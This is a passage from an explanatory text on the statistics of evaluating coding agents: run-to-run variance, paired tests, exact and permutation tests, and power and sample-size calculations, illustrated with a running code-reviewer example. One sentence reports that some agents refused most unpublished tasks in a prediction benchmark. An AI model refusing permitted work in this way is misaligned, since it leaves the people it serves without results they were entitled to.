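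On a small benchmark, one unlucky episode can create an apparent effect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared two configurations on five tasks, and one scored 0.054 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that lead came from a single task, where it led by 0.300. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the gap on that task was zero.

### Do teams vary more than single agents?

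Scores probably vary more between identical runs when a team of agents does the task, because each agent adds model calls and each call is another chance for two runs to diverge. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026), a single agent made about 19 to 22 tool calls per task, while a team made 44 to 140. *CodeTeam* (2026), which presents a team of agents that writes whole code repositories, states that multi-agent workflows "can amplify variability" and therefore repeats every task five times.

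But agents can also correct one another. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among three agents is then right 90% of the time, and its results vary less than a single agent's. A chain of three agents in which every step has to succeed is right only 51% of the time, so its results are almost as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Teams did better than single agents in one of the few direct comparisons. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) had agents plan routes for nine robots that must not collide. The single agent planned all nine routes. In the team, three agents planned three routes each, and a coordinator accepted a change only after an exact check confirmed that it improved the whole plan. Ilin and Richtárik tested both systems 20 times on each of two maps. They also tested a team whose agents received no information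 about the other agents' robots, with 10 runs per map.

The table shows standard deviations between runs. The "gap" is the difference in cost between the final plan and the best possible one, and each collision adds 100.

| | Single agent | Team | Team without information about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, map 1 | 10.5 | 2.7 | 109.2 |
| Gap, map 2 | 44.4 | 12.6 | 153.4 |
| Search time, map 1 (seconds) | 398 | 227 | 172 |
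| Search time, map 2 (seconds) | 366 | 202 | 87 |

The team's search time varied a little over half as much as the single agent's, and the quality of its plans varied about a quarter as much. The result for search time was similar on a larger task with 18 robots on two floors, although Ilin and Richtárik assembled those team runs from their earlier recordings instead of running the team again.

The last column suggests that the stability came from the coordination and not from the number of agents. Without information about one another's robots, the agents often left collisions in the plan, and its quality varied far more than with a single agent. (Search times varied less because many of these searches got stuck early.)

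The stopping rule also made the team look more consistent. Every search ended once the plan was free of collisions and within 9 points of the best possible cost. The team reached this target in 39 of 40 runs and the single agent in 32, so nearly all the team's results fell in the same narrow range. The team also made more model calls, so the budgets were not equal.

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in groups of one to eight agents that discussed exam questions. Results generally became less stable as the group grew. Some of the largest groups gave more stable results again, but only because they failed consistently. The evidence is limited because each group answered only 17 questions per subject, three times each, and one changed answer moves the score by about 6 points.

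The comparison by Ilin and Richtárik is the stronger of the two, but it covers one kind of task, with an exact check that most teams lack. Whether a team varies more than a single agent seems to depend on how its members combine their work, so the baseline's standard deviation may not apply to the team. Jarmak points out that the variation depends on the model, the tasks and the evaluation setup together, so builders have to measure it for each system.

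### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

To separate the luck of individual episodes from the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard formula. Suppose a system attempts N tasks R times each, and write pᵢ for its probability of success on task i. The formula uses two quantities:

- Between-task variance (σ_b²) is the variance of pᵢ from one task to another. It is high if a system nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.
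- Run-to-run variance (μ_w) is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single pass-or-fail episode. It is zero for a task whose outcome never changes and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance of success.

The variance of the score follows in three steps:

1. The average of R episodes on task i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R. Across tasks, this averages μ_w/R.
2. The tasks themselves differ in difficulty, so the result on a randomly chosen task has a total variance of σ_b² + μ_w/R.
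3. The score is an average over N tasks, which divides the variance by N.

Variance of the score = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

The standard error is the square root of this variance. As R increases, μ_w/R approaches zero, but σ_b² stays the same. A score for these particular tasks has a smaller variance, μ_w/(NR), because the tasks are fixed rather than sampled.

In the running example, the baseline solves 60% of its 100 bugs. For pass-or-fail tasks, σ_b² and μ_w always add up to the success rate times the failure rate, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose that σ_b² is 0.14 and μ_w is 0.10. The baseline's score then has the following standard errors:

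| Runs | For tasks like these | For these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 3.7 points | 0 |

The 3.2 points in the last column are also the standard deviation to expect between single runs. The five baseline runs in the example scored between 56 and 64%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so they fit the assumed values well.

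Going from one run to five reduces the standard error for tasks like these by 0.9 points, and adding more runs could reduce it by at most another 0.3. These figures are for the score of one system. A comparison of two systems on the same tasks can be more precise, because both attempt the same easy and hard bugs.

Zhou and colleagues use the term "variance ceiling" for the largest factor by which repeated runs can reduce the variance. It is the variance with one run divided by the variance with unlimited runs, or 1 + μ_w/σ_b². In the example, it is 1 + 0.10/0.14 = 1.71, so repetition can shrink the standard error by at most 24%.

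They measured the ceiling for 16 models on 99 programming problems from the website LeetCode, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. The median ceiling was 1.34 over the 14 models with comparable settings, so unlimited runs would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. About 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs, which left little variation for repetition to average out.

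### Five runs of one task are not five tasks

In the example, the standard error of the effect is 4.0 points for tasks like these and 1.4 points for these 100 tasks. Treating the 500 episodes per system as independent results would give √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points, which is far too small for the first and too large for the second. On the LeetCode problems, intervals calculated this way were about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the existing ones.

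The mistake is to ignore that episodes on the same task resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + μ_w)

If ρ is 1, a task has the same outcome in every run, so repeating it adds no information. If ρ is 0, all tasks are equally hard, so five runs of one task are as informative as one run of five tasks. In the example, ρ is 0.14/0.24 = 0.58.

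The design effect, 1 + (R − 1)ρ, is the factor by which the mistake understates the variance. With five runs on tasks like these, it is 1 + 4 × 0.58 = 3.3. The 500 episodes carry about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the correct standard error is √3.3 times 2.2 points, which brings it back to 4.0.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation to measure how reliably a single run reflects real differences between configurations. Agents sometimes fail to make a genuine attempt, for example because they run the wrong program. These failures can dominate the variance, so the paper separately calculates how often an agent makes a genuine attempt and how much its scores vary when it does.

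### Estimating the two variances

A builder can estimate both variances from as few as two runs per task. For task i, p̂ᵢ is the share of its R runs that succeeded. The estimate of μ_w is the average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) across tasks, multiplied by R/(R − 1) to correct for underestimating the variance when there are few runs. The estimate of σ_b² is the variance of the p̂ᵢ across tasks minus μ_w/R, the part of that variance due to chance.

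The results that Podivilov and colleagues report from five runs of their coding benchmark make it possible to try this on an agent:

| Runs passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) is 0.103, so μ_w is about 0.103 × 5/4 = 0.13. The p̂ᵢ have a variance of 0.10, and subtracting 0.13/5 gives a σ_b² of about 0.07. The intraclass correlation is then 0.37 and the ceiling about 2.7, so unlimited runs could shrink the standard error by almost 40%. These estimates are rough because there are only 32 cases, but the ceiling is well above the 1.05 to 1.71 that Zhou and colleagues found for LeetCode problems.

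Other agents fall between these results. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks, which implies a μ_w of about 0.11 and a ceiling of about 2. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 1.4 for Devstral-2 with nano-agent. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants on 213 scenarios, differences between repeated conversations were the largest source of variation for every model examined, and they accounted for 40 to 80% of the variance in scores graded by a language model.

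Repeating runs therefore seems more worthwhile for many agents than for models that write a short program in one go. Zhou and colleagues limit their figures to one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3 and say that systems using tools over several turns need separate measurements.

The formulas also assume that episodes are independent once the task is known. This assumption fails if a system learns during a run, as some web agents do by storing notes from earlier tasks. One misleading note could then cause many later episodes in the same run to fail. A builder can check for this by comparing the standard deviation between runs with √(μ_w/N), the value expected if episodes are independent. If the observed value is clearly larger, episodes within a run are positively correlated, and the formulas understate the score's uncertainty.

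## Which test fits the comparison, and how many tasks does it need?

The builder's experiment produced 1,000 rows of data, one for each system, bug and run, and each row records a success or a failure. A test that uses only the two averages, 60% and 64%, discards most of that information. A suitable test accounts for the fact that both systems attempted the same 100 bugs and that five attempts at one bug are more alike than attempts at five different bugs.

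### The standard error of a paired difference

In a paired comparison, both systems attempt the same tasks and the builder compares their results task by task. This helps because a task that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes little.

The derivation resembles the one for a single score. Here δᵢ is the reviewer's effect on bug i (rᵢ − bᵢ), and σ_δ² is the variance of this effect across bugs. As before, there are N tasks and R runs, and μ_w is the run-to-run variance, which we assume is the same for both systems.

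1. On each bug, subtract the baseline's success rate over R runs from the success rate with the reviewer. The result is δᵢ plus noise.
2. The noise in each success rate has an average variance of μ_w/R. The two systems ran separately, so their noise is independent and the variances add up to 2μ_w/R.
3. The effect itself differs between bugs, so the result on a randomly chosen bug has a total variance of σ_δ² + 2μ_w/R.
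4. Averaging over N bugs divides the variance by N.

Standard error of the difference = √[(σ_δ² + 2μ_w/R) / N]

Miller gives a more general version, in which the systems can differ in their run-to-run variance and their number of runs.

The between-task variance σ_b², which made up most of the uncertainty in a single score, has dropped out. Differences in difficulty between the bugs no longer matter, only differences in the reviewer's effect from bug to bug.

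Suppose σ_δ² is 0.02 and μ_w is 0.10. The reviewer's effect then has a standard deviation of √0.02, or 14 points. A reviewer that adds 4 points on average could easily add 18 on one bug and subtract 10 on another. The standard error is √[(0.02 + 0.04)/100], or 2.45 points, which replaces the round figure of 3 points used so far. The observed gain is 1.63 standard errors from zero, so p is about 0.10, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to +8.8 points.

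### Four standard errors from the same data

Other calculations on the same 1,000 rows give very different answers.

| Calculation | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, for tasks like these | 2.45 points | 0.10 |
| Paired, for these 100 tasks alone | 2.0 points | 0.046 |
| Ignoring the pairing | 5.6 points | 0.47 |
| Treating 500 episodes per system as independent | 3.1 points | 0.19 |

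If the builder cares only about these 100 bugs, the choice of bugs adds no randomness, so σ_δ² drops out of the formula. The standard error is then √(0.04/100), or 2.0 points, and the gain becomes significant at the 5% level. Both p-values are valid. The p of 0.046 is evidence that the reviewer helped on this benchmark, and the p of 0.10 is weaker evidence that it helps on similar bugs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also treat these as different goals. The builder has to choose the goal before seeing the data to avoid the temptation to pick whichever calculation is significant.

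The calculation for fixed tasks is still useful for judging whether a score has changed at all. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, used it for a baseline that attempted 128 tasks four times each. The baseline failed most of these tasks every time, so its total varied little. The variation within tasks gave a standard deviation of 1.01 points for one system and 1.44 points for the difference between two. A formula that treated all 512 episodes as independent gave 1.75 points for one system. When the same baseline ran again in a separate session, it solved 97 episodes instead of 103, a change well within the expected noise.

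An unpaired comparison combines the standard errors of the two scores, about 4.0 and 3.9 points, as √(4.0² + 3.9²). This would be correct if each system had attempted its own set of 100 bugs, and it is the only option for a reader who has only the two published scores and their standard errors. But a builder who has results for every task would lose a lot of precision this way. The variance is 5.2 times as large as in the paired comparison, so each system would need about 520 bugs to match the precision that pairing achieves with 100.

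Pairing helps this much because the two systems share their first agent. The variances assumed above imply a correlation of 0.93 between their success probabilities on the same bugs. The correlation would be lower for unrelated systems, so pairing would help less. In Miller's example of two models with a correlation of 0.5 and no run-to-run noise, pairing reduces the variance by only a third.

Treating the episodes as independent gives the wrong standard error for any useful question. Ignoring the pairing makes it too large, while ignoring the similarity between repeated attempts at the same bug makes it too small. With five runs the first error is bigger, so the result of 3.1 points is too high. With 20 runs, the same method would give 1.5 points, when the correct figure for tasks like these is 1.7.

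### The paired t-test

Much current practice in testing language models goes back to Miller's 2024 paper, which makes five recommendations:

- Calculate the standard error of every score using the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve.
- If tasks come in related groups, calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for the resemblance within groups.
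- Reduce run-to-run noise by repeating tasks, or by reading the model's probability of the correct answer directly.
- Compare two systems through their differences on individual tasks.
- Before the experiment, calculate how large an effect it could detect.

Reading probabilities directly works for a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a single token. It is no use for an agent whose success depends on hundreds of steps. The other recommendations carry over to agents, and together they lead to a paired t-test:

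1. Average the five runs, so that each system has one success rate per bug.
2. Subtract, which leaves 100 differences.
3. Calculate their mean (4 points) and their standard deviation (24.5 points in the example).
4. Divide the standard deviation by √100 to get the standard error, 2.45 points.
5. Divide the mean by the standard error, which gives t = 1.63, and look up the p-value in the t-distribution with 99 degrees of freedom (the number of tasks minus one).

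Because the builder estimated the standard deviation from the data, the test uses the t-distribution, which is slightly wider than the normal curve. The extra width raises the p-value from 0.10 to 0.11. The builder doesn't need to estimate σ_δ² and μ_w separately, since the spread of the 100 differences already reflects both.

The test assumes that the tasks are independent. That assumption fails if, for example, many bugs come from the same code repository and the reviewer is good at that repository's style of code. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision single scores lose in this way, using public results from 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. When 20 tasks came from each of two repositories, it rose to 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks gave about the same precision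 as 26 random ones. The loss was much greater for mathematics problems that are variants of a template. The standard deviation was 9.2 points for ten variants of each of ten templates, compared with 2.7 points for 100 different templates.

Clustered standard errors correct for the resemblance between tasks from the same repository if there are many repositories. With only a few, the data contain too little information about how repositories differ. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole repositories, and its 95% intervals covered the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Estimating the resemblance from earlier systems' results and using it to widen the interval restored coverage to 94–95%. The median intraclass correlation within repositories was small, at 0.034. If the reviewer's effects were equally similar within repositories and the 100 bugs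 came from ten repositories, ten from each, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.034 = 1.31, and the standard error would rise from 2.45 to 2.8 points.

### Does the normal curve work on a small benchmark?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the central limit theorem needs large samples, while specialized benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of tasks. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 tasks, each with a true success rate drawn at random between 0 and 100%, and checked whether the usual confidence interval contained that rate. They repeated the whole simulation five times.

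Even with 100 tasks, 95% intervals from the normal formula covered the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with fewer tasks, and bootstrap intervals had the same problem. The normal formula also fails when a system gets a perfect score. If a system solves 20 out of 20 tasks, its estimated standard error is zero, as if its true success rate were certain to be 100%.

For a single pass-or-fail score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true success rate compatible with the observed score, and for 20 out of 20 it extends from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible success rates before the test, and updates it with the results. Both had close to the right coverage at every sample size tested.

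They also simulated paired comparisons, and on small samples all the non-Bayesian methods they tried fell well short of their nominal coverage. For such comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two systems.

The objection applies less to the reviewer experiment. The 92.5% is an average over all success rates, including those near 0 and 100%, where the normal curve fits worst. When the true rate is exactly 60% on 100 tasks, the same formula gives an interval that contains it about 94.8% of the time. Averages over five runs also follow the normal curve more closely than single pass-or-fail results do.

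The Bayesian alternative also has a weakness. In the paired simulations, the two systems' success rates were independent and equally likely to take any value, so they differed by 33 points on average. Adding a reviewer to an existing agent rarely changes the success rate that much, so a prior that expects smaller effects would suit the comparison better. Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad priors so that the data determine the result, and they report that coverage was generally no worse than with the normal formula, even when the prior was mismatched.

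A paired t-test is reasonable for 100 bugs of mixed difficulty. It is much harder to justify with 10 or 20 tasks, or with a larger benchmark on which the two systems nearly always have the same outcome.

### Exact tests

Exact tests don't rely on the normal curve. If each system attempts each task once, the standard choice is McNemar's test:

1. Count the gains, meaning tasks that only the system with the factor solved.
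2. Count the regressions, meaning tasks that only the baseline solved.
3. Set aside the tasks with the same outcome for both systems.
4. If the factor had no average effect, a gain and a regression would be equally likely, like heads and tails. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

With the variances assumed above, the two systems would differ in outcome on about 22 of the 100 bugs in a single run. A four-point lead could consist of 13 gains and 9 regressions (p = 0.52). A significant result would require at least 17 gains and at most 5 regressions, a 12-point lead.

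*The Regression Tax* (2026) used this test to judge whether libraries of skills that agents can use during a task improved performance on 486 tasks. The paper notes that a library with many gains can still fall short of significance if it causes nearly as many regressions. The study ran each condition once per task, so it could not estimate run-to-run variance. The p-value still accounts for independent noise, because luck in single episodes produces both gains and regressions.

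McNemar's test is not suitable for five runs per task. Pairing the runs by order (first with first, second with second) would give 500 pairs, but the five pairs from each bug are not independent.

A permutation test can use all five runs. If the reviewer changes nothing on any bug, then it is arbitrary which of a bug's two success rates belongs to which system. The builder can therefore swap them at random, which reverses the sign of that bug's difference:

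1. Reverse the sign of each of the 100 differences with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate the mean of the new differences.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed 4 points.

In the example, this gives a p-value of about 0.11, the same as the t-test. The test's null hypothesis is that the reviewer has no effect on any bug, which is a stronger claim than having no effect on average. This difference matters little with 100 bugs but can matter with ten, if a few large gains offset many small losses.

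If the claim is only about these 100 bugs, the builder can instead shuffle each bug's ten episodes between the two systems, which gives a p-value of about 0.05.

### The smallest p-value an exact test can give

With n differences there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of signs. The most extreme result is that all the differences favor the same system, and a two-sided test also counts the pattern in which they all favor the other system. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/2ⁿ, however large the effect is.

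| Number of differences | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method chooses the training tasks from which a system learns which agents should write to each other. They compared it with choosing tasks at random on several benchmarks, including ALFWorld, where agents act in a simulated environment over many steps. On ALFWorld they had five paired runs, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, and they did not perform a test.

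Runs were a sensible unit for that comparison because each run trained a new communication structure and used it for all its test tasks. A structure that happened to work well could raise the results on many tasks at once, so more test tasks would not have made up for having only five structures.

The builder in the running example could also test by run. The five differences in the first section's scores are +11, −4, +5, +4 and +4 points. Of the 32 possible sign patterns, 8 have a mean at least 4 points from zero, so p is 0.25. But the builder doesn't have to pair the runs, because nothing connects the first run of one system with the first run of the other. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.008. The group averages differ by at least 4 points in 30 of them, so p is 0.12. This test concerns the same 100 bugs as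 the calculation that gave 0.046, but it estimates the noise from only ten totals, whereas that calculation treated the noise within each bug as known.

When two configurations share only a few tasks, the smallest p-value a permutation test can give may also be too high to show significance. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agent configurations on predicting the results of laboratory experiments, including 16 unpublished tasks. Some agents refused most of the unpublished tasks, so some pairs of configurations had only one or two of them in common. No permutation test could have found a significant difference between those pairs on these tasks.

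### Resampling tasks or modeling them

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the benchmark as a stand-in for the wider population of tasks:

1. Draw 100 bugs at random from the 100 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every bug drawn, keep all the runs of both systems.
3. Calculate the difference between the systems on this new set.
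4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For a plain average, the bootstrap interval is nearly the same as the one from the t-test, and Miller considers the extra work unnecessary. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the ratio Γ. However, it can't make up for having too few tasks, because it only reuses the ones already in the benchmark.

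The builder has to resample whole tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) does so because all attempts at a task share its goal, tools and environment. The paper also reports a rerun of one unchanged agent on the same tasks three days later. The success rate was the same, but the interval for the difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points. Rerunning an unchanged system is a simple way to check how large a difference noise can produce.

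Resampling runs as well as tasks counts run-to-run noise twice, because the run averages already contain it. In the reviewer example, this would raise the standard error from 2.45 to about 3.0 points. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design, resamples both, randomly drawing tasks and then three runs within each task. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific problems, avoids the double counting by resampling tasks to compare five-run averages, and it reports run-to-run variance separately.

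A mixed-effects logistic model describes every episode directly. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds of success = α + uᵢ + (β + vᵢ)x

Here x is 1 if the reviewer is present and 0 if not, α is the baseline's level on a typical bug, and β is the reviewer's typical effect. The term uᵢ lets difficulty vary from bug to bug, and vᵢ does the same for the reviewer's effect. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions, and the test is whether β differs from zero. Leaving out vᵢ means assuming that the reviewer has the same effect on the log-odds of every bug, which usually makes the result look too certain.

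A mixed-effects model is worth the trouble when the data are uneven, because it can handle missing runs, bugs grouped by repository, or several language models in one experiment. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used simpler tests to compare language models on the same 19 tasks, with ten runs each. The paper acknowledges that a mixed-effects model would have been more appropriate because the language models shared their tasks.

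The disadvantages are extra assumptions and a result that is harder to interpret. If β were the same for every bug, a four-point average gain would correspond to a β of about 0.4, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. That β would add 10 points on a bug with a 50% chance of success, 3 points on one with a 90% chance, and almost nothing on a bug that the baseline never solves. When every bug has the same number of runs, as in the example, a t-test on the task averages is simpler and estimates the effect in points.

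### How many tasks are enough?

Rearranging the standard error gives the number of tasks that a paired comparison needs. For a true effect δ, a 5% significance level and 80% power:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_δ² + 2μ_w/R) / δ²

The reviewer experiment was too small. If the reviewer adds 4 points, the true effect is 1.63 standard errors, and the experiment had about a 37% chance of a significant result. For 80% power at five runs, it would need 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.04², or about 295 bugs. Detecting the builder's smallest effect of interest, 2 points, would require about 1,180 bugs.

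In a similar example, Miller calculates that detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 969 questions even without run-to-run noise, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Few agent benchmarks are that large, so many can detect only large effects.

For the effect size, the builder should enter the smallest effect of interest rather than the gain just observed, which luck may have inflated. The variances can come from a small pilot with at least two runs per task. Subtracting 2μ_w/R from the variance of the task differences gives an estimate of σ_δ². Earlier results on the same benchmark can also help. Qiu's study used the results of ten earlier systems to predict, usually to within 3%, how much concentrating tasks in two or more repositories would increase a typical new system's standard deviation.

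If the benchmark already exists, the builder can solve the formula for the smallest difference the benchmark could reliably detect. Tu and colleagues did this for every pair of configurations, using 100 public tasks with one run each. After correction for 78 comparisons, the smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.115 to 0.266, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1. They found no significant differences among the six best configurations, whose average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.48 and were too close for the experiment to rank reliably.

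### More tasks or more runs?

If a new task takes no more resources than another run of an old one, adding tasks is the better way to support a general claim. The table shows different ways to allocate 500 episodes per system, using the variances from the example and a true effect of 4 points.

| Bugs | Runs of each | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.1 points | 48% |
| 250 | 2 | 2.2 points | 45% |
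| 100 | 5 | 2.45 points | 37% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.8 points | 29% |
| 25 | 20 | 3.5 points | 21% |

Often, though, the benchmark has a fixed size and the builder can only add runs. Extra runs help more in a paired comparison than for a single score. For the baseline's own score, unlimited runs could reduce the standard error by at most 24% compared with one run, because bugs still differ in difficulty. Pairing removes most of those differences, so most of the remaining variation is run-to-run noise. In the example, one run per bug gives a standard error of 4.7 points for the difference, and unlimited runs would reduce it to 1.4 points, a drop of 70%.

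Most of this benefit comes early. By ten runs, 2μ_w/R has fallen to 0.02, the same as σ_δ², and further runs reduce a shrinking share of the variance. Even unlimited runs on the same 100 bugs could not reliably detect an effect below 3.96 points, so reaching 80% power for a four-point effect would take about 520 runs of each system, or 104,000 episodes in total. Five runs of each system on 295 bugs would reach the same power with 2,950 episodes.

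*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) provides an example of this limit. The study followed 27 lineages of harnesses, or scaffolds, that models had revised. The smallest average improvement it could detect was about 6.4 points, and unlimited repeats of every evaluation would have lowered that only to about 5.9. Evaluating each version ten times instead of once would have cost an extra $145,000. By the authors' estimate, 126 lineages would cost about $85,000 and, with the same spread of results, lower the detectable improvement to about 3 points.

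Adding runs helps more than adding tasks in two situations. One is when the claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark, such as a company's own recurring jobs. Then σ_δ² doesn't affect the power calculation, and ten runs on the 100 bugs give 80% power to detect a four-point effect.

The other is when new tasks are expensive. Someone has to find each bug, write tests for it and check that they work. Let c be the cost of a new task divided by the cost of one more episode with each system. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when:

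R = √(c × 2μ_w/σ_δ²)

In the example, 2μ_w/σ_δ² is 10, so five runs are best if a new bug costs 2.5 times as much as another pair of episodes, and 20 are best if it costs 40 times as much.

The ratio 2μ_w/σ_δ² varies between factors. Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at two levels of reasoning effort on the same 100 tasks. The interval for the difference implies that the per-task differences have a variance of about 0.072, and repeated runs on 29 of the tasks suggest that about 0.045 of this was run-to-run noise. The ratio would then be only about 1.7, though the noise estimate is very rough. For a factor like this, the best number of runs is less than half the best number for the reviewer at the same costs.

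Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably remove noise, and Miller warns that it can do harm even when it does. Suppose a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, it would always answer each question the same way, so the run-to-run variance would vanish. But each question would be either always right or always wrong, so the between-task variance, which more runs can't reduce, would triple from 1/12 to 1/4.

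## What goes wrong when a p-value becomes a two-way label?

The reviewer experiment had about a 37% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points. If every factor without a significant gain is labeled "negative", as in Fan and colleagues' Class II, an experiment like this would give that label to a factor with a true 4-point gain about 63% of the time.

### The errors among 100 factors

Suppose builders test 100 factors, each in an experiment as large and as noisy as the reviewer's. Twenty of the factors add 4 points and the other 80 have no effect. About 37% of the helpful factors, or 7, show a significant gain, and the rule labels the other 13 negative. At the 5% level, about 4 of the 80 useless factors also give a significant result, but half of those are losses, so only about 2 are labeled positive.

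The second column of figures repeats the calculation for experiments with 80% power, which would take about 295 bugs each.

| | 37% power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, labeled positive | 7 | 16 |
| Helpful, labeled negative | 13 | 4 |
| Useless, labeled positive | 2 | 2 |
| Useless, labeled negative | 78 | 78 |

The positive label is fairly reliable. Even at 37% power, nearly four in five of the factors that receive it are labeled correctly. The negative label is right 86% of the time, only slightly more often than the 80% a builder would achieve by calling all 100 factors negative without running anything.

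These shares depend on how many factors help, which is hard to know. If 50 of the 100 added 4 points, the rule would label 31 of them negative, and 39% of all negative labels would be wrong. Builders presumably try features they have some reason to believe in, so well over 20% of factors could plausibly help.

Larger experiments mislabel fewer helpful factors as negative, but the number of false positives stays at 2 because the significance level fixes the false positive rate. The two-way rule does not fix the rate of misses, which depends on how many tasks and runs the builder used.

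### Two careful teams

Suppose two teams independently test the same helpful factor, without mistakes, in experiments of this size. Both label it positive 14% of the time (0.37²), both label it negative 40% of the time (0.63²), and they disagree 47% of the time. When they disagree, readers of the two papers would probably look for an explanation in the prompts or the choice of model, though the results differ only by chance. Agreement isn't reassuring either, since the teams are almost three times as likely to agree on the wrong label as on the right one.

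At 80% power, the teams would still disagree 32% of the time.

The p-values behind the labels are just as unstable. If the builder repeated the reviewer experiment many times and the true gain were 4 points, the middle 80% of the estimates would run from 0.9 points (p = 0.73) to 7.1 points (p = 0.004). The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would ignore the first result and celebrate the second. The two results are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, a difference of 1.53. Because both contain noise, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, so the results are only 1.1 standard errors apart, which could easily happen between two copies of the same experiment.

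### Why the gains that pass are too large

In the reviewer experiment, a gain has to reach 1.96 × 2.45, or 4.8 points, to be significant. If the reviewer truly adds 4 points, every significant gain therefore overstates its effect. Write δ for the true effect and s for the standard error. The average significant gain is:

δ + s × φ(c) / [1 − Φ(c)], where c = 1.96 − δ/s

Here φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area under the curve beyond c. With δ = 4 and s = 2.45, c is 0.33, the height is 0.378 and the area is 0.372. The average significant gain is then 4 + 2.45 × 1.02, or about 6.5 points. The estimates that miss the threshold average about 2.5 points. All the estimates together average 4 points, which equals δ, so the bias comes entirely from looking only at the significant ones.

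Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M error (M for magnitude). They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. They also describe the Type S error (S for sign), in which a significant estimate has the wrong sign. Lu, Qiu and Deng, in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*, derive an exact formula for the expected exaggeration, counting significant results in both directions. The table applies these ideas to the reviewer experiment.

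| True effect | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 5.8 points | 5.8 | 13% |
| 2 points | 13% | 6.0 points | 3.0 | 2% |
| 4 points | 37% | 6.5 points | 1.6 | under 0.1% |
| 6.9 points | 80% | 7.7 points | 1.1 | almost never |

In the third column, the average significant estimate barely changes when the true effect quadruples from 1 to 4 points, so a reported gain of 6 points gives very little information about which of these effects produced it. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggerated estimates become a problem below about 50% power, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem below about 10%.

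Their own example is a published finding that unusually attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of 2,972 respondents, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, this sample would be so small for the effect that a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference by a factor of 8 on average.

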